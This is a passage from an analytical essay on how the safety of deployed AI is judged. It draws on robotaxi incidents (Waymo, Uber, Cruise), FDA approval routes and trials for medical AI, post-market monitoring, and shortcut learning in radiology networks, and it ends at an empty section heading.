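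A different kind of failure occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot enforce rules, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a wide street. It sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop.

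In this case the software stopped the car and sent a relevant question to a person, who answered it wrongly. Changing the rule about blocking buses could not have prevented that error. Other figures suggest that the violations had more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the recalled fault, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Atlanta's schools had counted nine by late January, and their tally began in May 2025, three months before the faulty release. A total of school-bus violations therefore combines failures that need different repairs.

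On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but that NHTSA kept the total confidential. The query will also examine what caused these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) adds that the company wants to discuss how recall procedures should apply to driving software that changes over time.

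The fix may have reduced incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the query. Even if the fix had cut the weekly number of incidents by 70%, slightly more of them would have come after it than before. But if the incidents ended in March, when the citations did, they fell within about 15 school weeks. In that case, most incidents would have come after the fix only if the weekly number had dropped by less than about 40%. Neither calculation allows for fleet growth or closer monitoring by districts, both of which could raise the later count even if each car behaved better.

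Waymo's lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence. The period includes the summer holidays, and a citation usually requires a camera on the bus and a police officer to review the video.

### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars waiting at a stop sign by the school. She ran across the road in front of that car and into the path of the Waymo car, which was coming the other way at 17 miles per hour.

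Waymo said its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and the car braked to under 6 miles per hour before contact. According to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. This is a strong claim about reaction time, but it assumes the human driver would have approached at the same speed, and a careful driver slows down near a school when children are arriving.

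The difference that slowing down would have made can be estimated from Waymo's own figures. When a car brakes with constant force over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount:

final speed² = initial speed² − constant

For the Waymo car, the constant is at least 17² − 6² = 253. A car that braked equally hard over the same distance from 15 miles per hour would have stopped before reaching her, because 15² = 225 is less than 253. For Waymo's modelled human, the constant is 17² − 14² = 93, so a driver who approached at 10 miles per hour would have hit her at less than 3 miles per hour. These estimates are rough, but they leave out the shorter distance a slower car travels before its brakes take effect.

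The Waymo car was well below the 25-mile-per-hour limit where the crash happened, but a 15-mile-per-hour school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, or 1.6 seconds of travel at 17 miles per hour. Many human drivers would have gone faster, and some slower. Whether the car did better than a human therefore depends on whether the benchmark is a typical driver, an attentive driver at the same speed, or a driver who had already slowed down because of the school.

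NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school drove with appropriate care, given the school, the time of day and the presence of young pedestrians (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The relevant distinction is between an ordinary line of waiting cars and one that children may be getting out of. The Waymo car had itself just dropped off a passenger in front of the school.

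Injury statistics count this crash as one injured pedestrian. They would count a crash at 14 miles per hour the same way, so they don't reflect Waymo's fast braking. They also don't show whether the cars generally slow down near schools. A regulator could check that without waiting for a crash by comparing the cars' speeds on the same streets at drop-off time and at other hours.

The crash also weakens a reassurance Waymo gave in the school-bus recall, that its cars' sensors could still fully detect people while the cars were passing a bus. In Santa Monica the software detected the girl immediately, but the car still hit her because it had too little room to stop. Children who step out from behind a school bus create the same problem, which is a good reason to require drivers to wait even when the road looks clear.

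### Uber's test car in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, it detected her and classified her as a vehicle.
- Over the next four seconds, it switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". After each change, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not work out that she was crossing the road.
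- 1.2 seconds before impact, it recognised that a collision was imminent. It then held back from braking for one second, because Uber had added a delay to avoid emergency stops for false alarms.
- 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car, which hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. But saving her did not strictly require a correct label, because a system that kept a record of an unidentified object's positions could have predicted that it was moving into the car's lane. The software mainly needed to determine whether the object was crossing, and it lost the earlier positions that would have shown this each time it changed the object's label.

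The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It also criticised how Uber assessed risk and supervised its drivers. Investigators had to examine both the software and the safety driver to find the software fault and explain why nobody corrected it.

Uber's earlier crash record gave little warning. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous year and a half, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. An analyst could easily have concluded that other drivers were the main problem. The death would have been evidence, though not conclusive, that the fleet was less safe than human drivers. If the fleet had driven 3 million miles by then, human drivers would have caused about 0.03 deaths over the same distance, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had about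 a 3% chance of causing at least one death. Investigators identified the fault from the car's data, without needing this calculation.

### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, which dragged her about 20 feet.

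Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions because it clears the lane. Like Waymo's feature for keeping out of the way of buses, the rule was generally reasonable but dangerous in a case that the software failed to distinguish. Engineers whom Cruise hired to examine the crash concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking. Human drivers do not always meet that standard, and the one who first hit the pedestrian fled.

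Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and estimated in its recall filing that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that such collisions happened less than once in 10 million miles, Cruise would have needed about 30 million miles without one. Engineers could instead have tested how the software responded to a simulated person under the car, but only if they had thought of that situation.

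The case also shows how much investigators depend on the company for information. California's DMV said Cruise had at first shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Later that month, the state suspended Cruise's permits after determining, according to Blad, that the company's cars could not operate safely without a human driver. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

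### How often the failures happen

An investigation can prove that a failure is possible and explain how it happens, but it does not show how often it happens. It also does not establish whether human drivers do worse, because nobody reconstructs the decisions of each person who drives past a school bus.

By January, Austin's school district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles that passed its buses, and Waymo accounted for 24 of them, or about one in 290, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo's cars passed buses less often than other vehicles did only if they made up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and the district did not know that share.

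Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, also compared Waymo with people who received a violation in the first semester. About 98% of them did not receive a second, whereas Waymo kept receiving violations. The comparison is a fair criticism of how slowly the company corrected its cars, but it is misleading as a measure of driving because Waymo's many cars together meet far more buses than one person does.

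National estimates have the same gap. State directors of school transport estimate from surveys that drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year, but nobody can compare that with Waymo's rate without knowing how often drivers meet a stopped bus.

Failures are also more likely to be discovered in some places than in others. Austin found many violations partly because all its buses carry cameras. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents, which could mean that Waymo's cars behaved better there or that fewer cameras were recording them. Other distinctions may get attention only after repeated failures. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

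In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for a brief explanation of the software's decisions in each violation, with extra views of what the software perceived and planned wherever video alone did not explain the car's behaviour. The request therefore covers both the rate of failure and its cause.

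Gathering enough data on school buses might not take long. Peña said that Waymo's cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Suppose that before the fix a car wrongly passed one in every 1,000 stopped buses. About 3,000 encounters without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen, and about 30,000 without a violation would show that it had fallen at least tenfold. If most of the encounters Peña counts involve stopped buses, Waymo could record 3,000 within a few weeks of a repair and 30,000 within a school year. Someone would still have to check the video for violations that the software failed to recognise.

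## Clinical trials and the approval of medical AI

Medical researchers can randomly assign patients to care with or without an AI system and compare the two groups' outcomes. A well-run trial gives better outcome statistics than a crash record, because only chance determines which patients get the system. US law rarely requires such a trial before a company sells medical AI.

### Three routes to the US market

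The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most software that diagnoses disease or directs treatment as a medical device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes three routes to market.

Most companies use the 510(k) route, in which the company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* defines this as being as safe and effective as the predicate. If there is no suitable predicate and the risk is low or moderate, a company can apply for De Novo classification. It then has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, and later companies can use that device as their predicate. Premarket approval, the strictest route, applies to devices that could cause serious injury or illness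 and normally requires clinical studies.

A 510(k) application includes performance data, which FDA says can come from bench, animal or clinical testing. A company might run its program on a few hundred stored scans and compare the results with radiologists' readings. FDA's draft guidance *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification* lists situations that may call for clinical data, such as when other tests cannot establish equivalence. But a company can often get clearance without a trial of patient outcomes and without evidence of how its model reaches an answer.

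This is reasonable for some products. If a program measures the size of an organ, a radiologist can see whether it has drawn the outline in the right place. It is less reasonable for a program that looks for disease, especially when its predicate also had only limited testing. Lin and colleagues report that a third of the AI devices cleared by this route descend from devices without AI. Small losses can also add up over generations. If the original program found 90% of cancers and each new one had a detection rate 2 percentage points lower than its predicate's, the fifth one after the original would find 80%. A test on 300 scans would probably miss the difference between any program and its predicate.

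### How many devices researchers have tested on patients

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). None of them used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined the 903 devices listed by August 2024. Of these, 877 came through the 510(k) route, 22 through De Novo and two through premarket approval.

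Several teams have looked for prospective studies, in which researchers collect data after the study begins instead of reusing old scans. The most recent count is in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026).

| Review | Devices | With a prospective study | With a randomised trial | With results on patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
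| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 53 | 6 | 3 |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 53 | 12 | Not counted |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | 30 | Not counted | 3 |

These figures are lower limits. Lin and Windecker's teams relied on the summaries FDA publishes, and about half of the clinical studies that Windecker's team found there had no stated design. Abulibdeh's team followed links from FDA's pages to a trial registry and searched the medical literature automatically, so it could easily have missed trials that independent researchers ran after clearance. An earlier study, described by MedTech Dive, found prospective validation for 148 devices and randomised trials for 22. The two counts of three in the last column measure different things, because Lin's team accepted vital signs as a patient outcome and Abulibdeh's did not. Still, all the reviews found that randomised trials are rare.

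Devices without clinical studies may also be more likely to be recalled. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices whose summaries stated that there had been no clinical study, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Much of this difference may have other causes. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone programs. After adjusting for such characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device's risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around each estimate was much larger than the difference between them.

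### When an explanation removes the need for approval

Some software that advises doctors needs no FDA clearance at all, and this can depend on how well the company explains it. Congress created the exemption in 2016. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency revised twice in January 2026, software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
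- It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, laboratory results and treatment guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

For the last condition, the FDA recommends that companies identify the information the software uses and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software. It should also alert the doctor to anything unusual in the individual case, such as missing data.

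One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a patient's record, including the written report of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and doctors have enough time to consider its advice. The FDA classes it as a device because the company does not adequately disclose which information the program uses, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. If the company disclosed this, the same program with the same error rate could presumably go on sale without FDA review.

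The exemption therefore requires a kind of explanation, but one weaker than demonstrated understanding. It depends on what a doctor can check, and none of the four conditions sets a minimum accuracy. A company might use a post hoc explainer to produce the list of influential variables, and FDA doesn't recommend any test of whether those variables produced the output. The condition that a doctor can check the software's basis works best for software that applies published guidelines, because a doctor can look up the guideline and see whether it fits the patient.

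FDA also does not exempt software for urgent decisions from regulation as a medical device, because people under time pressure are more likely to follow a computer's suggestion without weighing other information. A program that uses blood pressure and smoking history to predict a patient's future risk of heart disease can be exempt, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is still regulated as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has still not defined when a decision counts as time-critical.

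In its January revision, FDA loosened the rule on single recommendations. It had expected exempt software to offer more than one option. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives only one, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that FDA made changes of this size without seeking public comment.

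A program that analyzes scans cannot qualify for the exemption, however good its explanations are. Most AI devices on the FDA's list are in radiology, so the exemption matters mainly for software that works from patients' records.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Most clinical studies of AI measure accuracy. Two measures of accuracy are sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Patient outcomes are things that matter to the patient directly, such as survival or sight, and an accurate test improves them only if patients then get treatment that helps.

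IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is one of the best-known AI devices in medicine. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, and gives a result without a doctor having to interpret the image. In 2018 Abràmoff and colleagues reported a trial with 900 diabetic patients at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs. Specialists at an independent centre used more detailed images to determine who had the disease. Among the 819 patients whose results the researchers could fully analyse, the program had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial. The FDA authorised the device through the De Novo route that year.

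The trial was unusually good evidence of accuracy, because ordinary clinic staff used the program on the kind of patient it was meant for, but it did not measure whether patients kept their sight. The program's design also provides some evidence of understanding, because it has separate detectors for the kinds of damage that eye doctors look for, such as small haemorrhages. Its developers therefore had reason to expect that it would not rely on some irrelevant feature of the photograph.

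A later randomised trial came closer to measuring patient outcomes. Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered 81 young people with diabetes an AI eye examination during a routine clinic visit and referred 83 others to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the others. Of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result, 16 saw a specialist, but the other nine did not get the follow-up they needed. In this setting, the program's convenience probably helped patients more than a few extra percentage points of accuracy would have.

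### The MASAI trial of breast screening

The strongest outcome evidence for medical AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that randomised more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, a program marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it (Lund University). The trial therefore tested radiologists working with AI. Early results showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026).

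Detecting more cancers does not necessarily improve health. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their main outcome. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. If AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

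Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Combining their rates with the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives approximate numbers of cancers:

| | With AI | Without AI |
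|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers | About 82 | About 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cases. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

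The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The extra detections would have raised it from 73.8% to about 78% even if there had been as many interval cancers as without AI. Some of those extra cancers were probably dangerous and would otherwise have been found by radiologists at a later screening, while others may never have caused harm. The trial's two years of follow-up are too short to distinguish them. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present that comparison as descriptive.

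MASAI still provides good grounds for using this system in similar screening programmes. Radiologists did far less reading, false alarms did not increase, and the trial ruled out a large increase in interval cancers, though it did not show that fewer women will die of breast cancer. It is the kind of prospective trial that London wants in place of explanations, and running it did not require anyone to know how the program recognises a tumour.

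### When hospitals, equipment or doctors change

The MASAI researchers acknowledged that all their mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). An earlier British study by De Vries and colleagues (2023) shows why this matters. They ran a commercial breast-screening program on past mammograms from about 56,000 women in one region. At the supplier's threshold, the program would have recalled 48% of women for further tests, compared with 5% in actual screening. Its recall rate also roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. The researchers could correct much of this by setting a new threshold for each software version, but only because they had noticed the change.

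Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a better-known failure, a model that the health-records company Epic developed to predict sepsis. Epic had reported that the model would score a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not 76% to 83% of the time. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where it did so only 63% of the time. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. About 7% of stays involved sepsis, so only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had the condition.

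A later study at Michigan by Kamran and colleagues (2024) points to a likely reason. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Such shortcuts, which researchers have also found in medical imaging, can produce a high score even when the predictions add little to what doctors already know.

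Hospitals adopted Epic's model without FDA clearance. Under current guidance, software that analyses patients' records to detect sepsis and alert staff is a medical device. But clearance might not have exposed the problem unless the company had tested the model at new hospitals and counted only alerts that came early enough to be useful.

Using AI can also change how well doctors perform without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopy. Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies performed without AI. The researchers suggest that doctors who got used to AI became less skilled or attentive without it. If so, a hospital whose AI system breaks down may do worse than it did before buying it, and the human benchmark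 for judging AI gets worse over time.

The study compared different periods, so other changes may explain part of the decline. Even with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before AI was introduced, and a loss of unaided skill would not fully account for that. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas.

### Updates that FDA approves in advance

A company that finds such a fault may want to retrain its model. FDA normally requires a new application for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in 2022, however, a company can ask FDA to approve certain future changes in advance, in what the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that the plan contain:

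- a description of each planned change, such as retraining the model on scans from a new type of scanner
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining and testing, with the results that the new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

If the new version passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without another application. A change outside the plan still needs the usual review.

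As with an update to a self-driving car, the agreed tests have to justify confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. How well they do this depends on what the company has to test. Suppose that 95% of the cancers in a test set are of a common type and 5% are of a rare one. If retraining raises sensitivity for the common type from 90% to 93% but lowers it for the rare type from 80% to 50%, overall sensitivity rises from 89.5% to about 90.9%. The update would pass a test that requires only that overall sensitivity not fall. FDA can prevent this by setting a separate requirement for the rare type, but a set of 300 cancers would include only 15 cases to test it on.

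### Monitoring after approval

The FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries after devices go on sale. Lin and colleagues found 489 such reports for the 691 devices they studied, including 30 injuries and one death. The reports cover only 36 of the devices, but the lack of reports for the other 655 is weak evidence that they are safe, because failures can go unreported. For example, if a radiologist and a program both miss a tumour, the patient may learn of it two years later, and it may not occur to anyone to report the program.

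Planned monitoring could find such errors, but few companies describe it. A review cited by Konrad and colleagues found that the FDA documents for only 62 of 692 AI devices (9%) included a prospective post-market surveillance study. Some companies may monitor their products without mentioning it in those documents. Konrad and colleagues would not authorise any high-stakes use without a monitoring plan, however strong the other evidence.

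*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals rely too much on occasional manual checks of average performance. It proposes two kinds of formal test, each with a known rate of false alarms.

One test compares patients' data from before and after deployment to detect changes, assuming at the start that both sets come from the same distribution. The inputs may differ because a hospital has bought new scanners, or a disease may become more common, as influenza does in winter. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but their relationship to the diagnosis changes, for example because doctors adopt a new definition of a disease.

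The other test asks whether the change has made the model worse by more than an acceptable amount. If M₀ is its performance before deployment, M₁ its performance now and τ the largest acceptable drop, the hospital looks for evidence that

M₀ − M₁ > τ

If it finds such evidence, it then looks for the groups of patients who are most affected.

Comparing inputs needs no diagnoses, so a hospital could notice within days that its scans look different. But many such changes are harmless, and concept drift can make a model worse without any change in the inputs. Measuring performance directly requires confirmed diagnoses, which are often slow or expensive to obtain. Dolin and colleagues regard the shortage of confirmed diagnoses as a main unsolved problem.

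A hospital may have too few confirmed cancers to notice quickly that a breast-screening program has become less accurate. Suppose the program found 90% of cancers when the FDA cleared it, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing if that falls to 80%, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. It needs about 70 women with confirmed cancer. If seven women in every 1,000 have cancer, the hospital has to screen about 10,000 women, then wait up to two years for missed cancers to appear. A small hospital might take several years to screen that many. Hospitals that use the same program could get an answer sooner by combining their data, although this would hide a fault that affects only one of them.

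A hospital could also check for particular errors directly by keeping a fixed set of difficult scans with known diagnoses and running the program on them after every update to the program or the scanners. This could reveal within a day that the program no longer detects a rare tumour.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing how far a state can reduce human review as evidence accumulates. An AI system from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit on 5 October 2026, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs.

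Supervision of the acne system becomes lighter in stages:

| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, Utah can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be enough evidence for mild skin treatments, but it would be poor evidence for a drug that can kill a patient who should not take it.

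These limits cover only errors that a physician can recognise from the information available. If a patient's rash turns out weeks later to be something other than acne, the error might not be counted. The limits also describe patients as a whole, not particular groups. Some acne creams, for example, are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 2% of patients were pregnant, the first 500 would include only about ten pregnant patients, and ten correct decisions would still be compatible with an error rate of 25% in that group. Utah could learn more by testing the system on a few hundred invented cases that differ only in whether the patient is pregnant.

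The weekly sample will have to reveal any later decline, and how soon it does depends on the sample's size. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and the system made a mistake in one of every 200, the sample would contain a mistake about once every ten weeks.

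## Controlled tests of whether a system uses the right features

Testers can give the system two invented acne patients who differ only in whether they are pregnant. If it prescribes both of them a cream that is unsuitable during pregnancy, it is ignoring a difference that should matter. Testers can also change something that should not matter, such as the patient's name, and check that the prescription stays the same. They need both kinds of test because a system that ignored everything about its patients would pass every test of the second kind, and one that reacted to any change could pass many of the first.

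Controlled tests can distinguish between systems that have the same ordinary accuracy. Suppose that half of 1,000 chest X-rays show pneumonia. Very ill patients are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine that prints a label in the corner, so the label appears on 90% of the pneumonia images and 10% of the healthy ones. Program A examines the lungs and is right 90% of the time. Program B looks only for the label, a shortcut that predicts the diagnosis but is not a sign of disease.

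| Images | Program A correct | Program B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 90% | 90% |
| Label removed from every image | 90% | 50% |
| Label removed where present and added where absent | 90% | 10% |
| Pneumonia images with the diseased patch painted over | 90% | 10% |

The ordinary test set contains a clue that program B relies on the label, because it is wrong about all 100 images in which the label and the disease disagree. But an analyst can see this only if somebody recorded which images had labels. If the label had matched the disease in every image, program B would have scored 100% and looked better than program A.

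### The model that treated asthma as protective

The best-known shortcut in medicine was learned by the pneumonia network, which scored asthma as protective when the benefit came from intensive care. It was discovered without a controlled test, in a mid-1990s US project that trained several kinds of model. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

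*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) recounts that the researchers discovered the asthma problem because they had also trained a program that produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of death, and they inferred that the networks had learned the same thing. They could have tested this by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and they knew several ways to repair the fault. They still rejected the networks, because there might be other faults that nobody had thought to look for. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

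Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC of 0.858 was slightly higher than those of logistic regression (0.843) and two less readable methods (0.846 and 0.849). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. Doctors could find these patterns by reading the model.

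Unlike an X-ray, the model's input was a list of only 46 facts about each patient, so a tester could also have changed each fact in turn.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find pneumonia on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without examining the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

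The network's AUC fell to 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It was also lower when measured within each original hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, where recognising the hospital was no help. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of images from the two. The metal markers that technicians use to label left and right revealed the hospital, but so did most other parts of the image.

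To test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
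| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Networks that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the exact order in the last column may be due to chance. But the drop from familiar to new hospitals was statistically significant in every group except the balanced one.

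Some early COVID-19 research created an even stronger shortcut. Several teams took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks this way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and found that the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

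DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between an image of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Because a network might react to any visible editing, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control. These swaps had much smaller effects.

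### How well familiar accuracy predicts new accuracy

Whether a network learns a shortcut can depend on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained groups of models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Models in the same group did about equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently in stress tests, such as one using retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. This supports the reply to London that equally accurate models may not stay equally accurate elsewhere. A company could therefore retrain a medical device on the same data, get the same score, and still release a version that does worse with a new camera.

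Accuracy in familiar conditions still helps predict which systems will do better elsewhere. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones usually stayed more accurate when conditions changed, though the relationship was weaker for some changes, including tissue slides from new hospitals. Zech's team saw something similar in networks trained on the hospitals' natural mix of patients. On patients from the hospitals where they were trained, the NIH network had an AUC of 0.750, the Mount Sinai network 0.802 and the combined network 0.931. Their order was the same in Indiana, where they scored 0.725, 0.756 and 0.815.

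Whether a higher score carries over therefore depends on what produced it, which cannot be determined from the score alone. More training data or a better method may help everywhere. But if the improvement comes from recognising the hospital, a higher score can be a warning, as the five engineered groups show.

### Medical questions with the image removed

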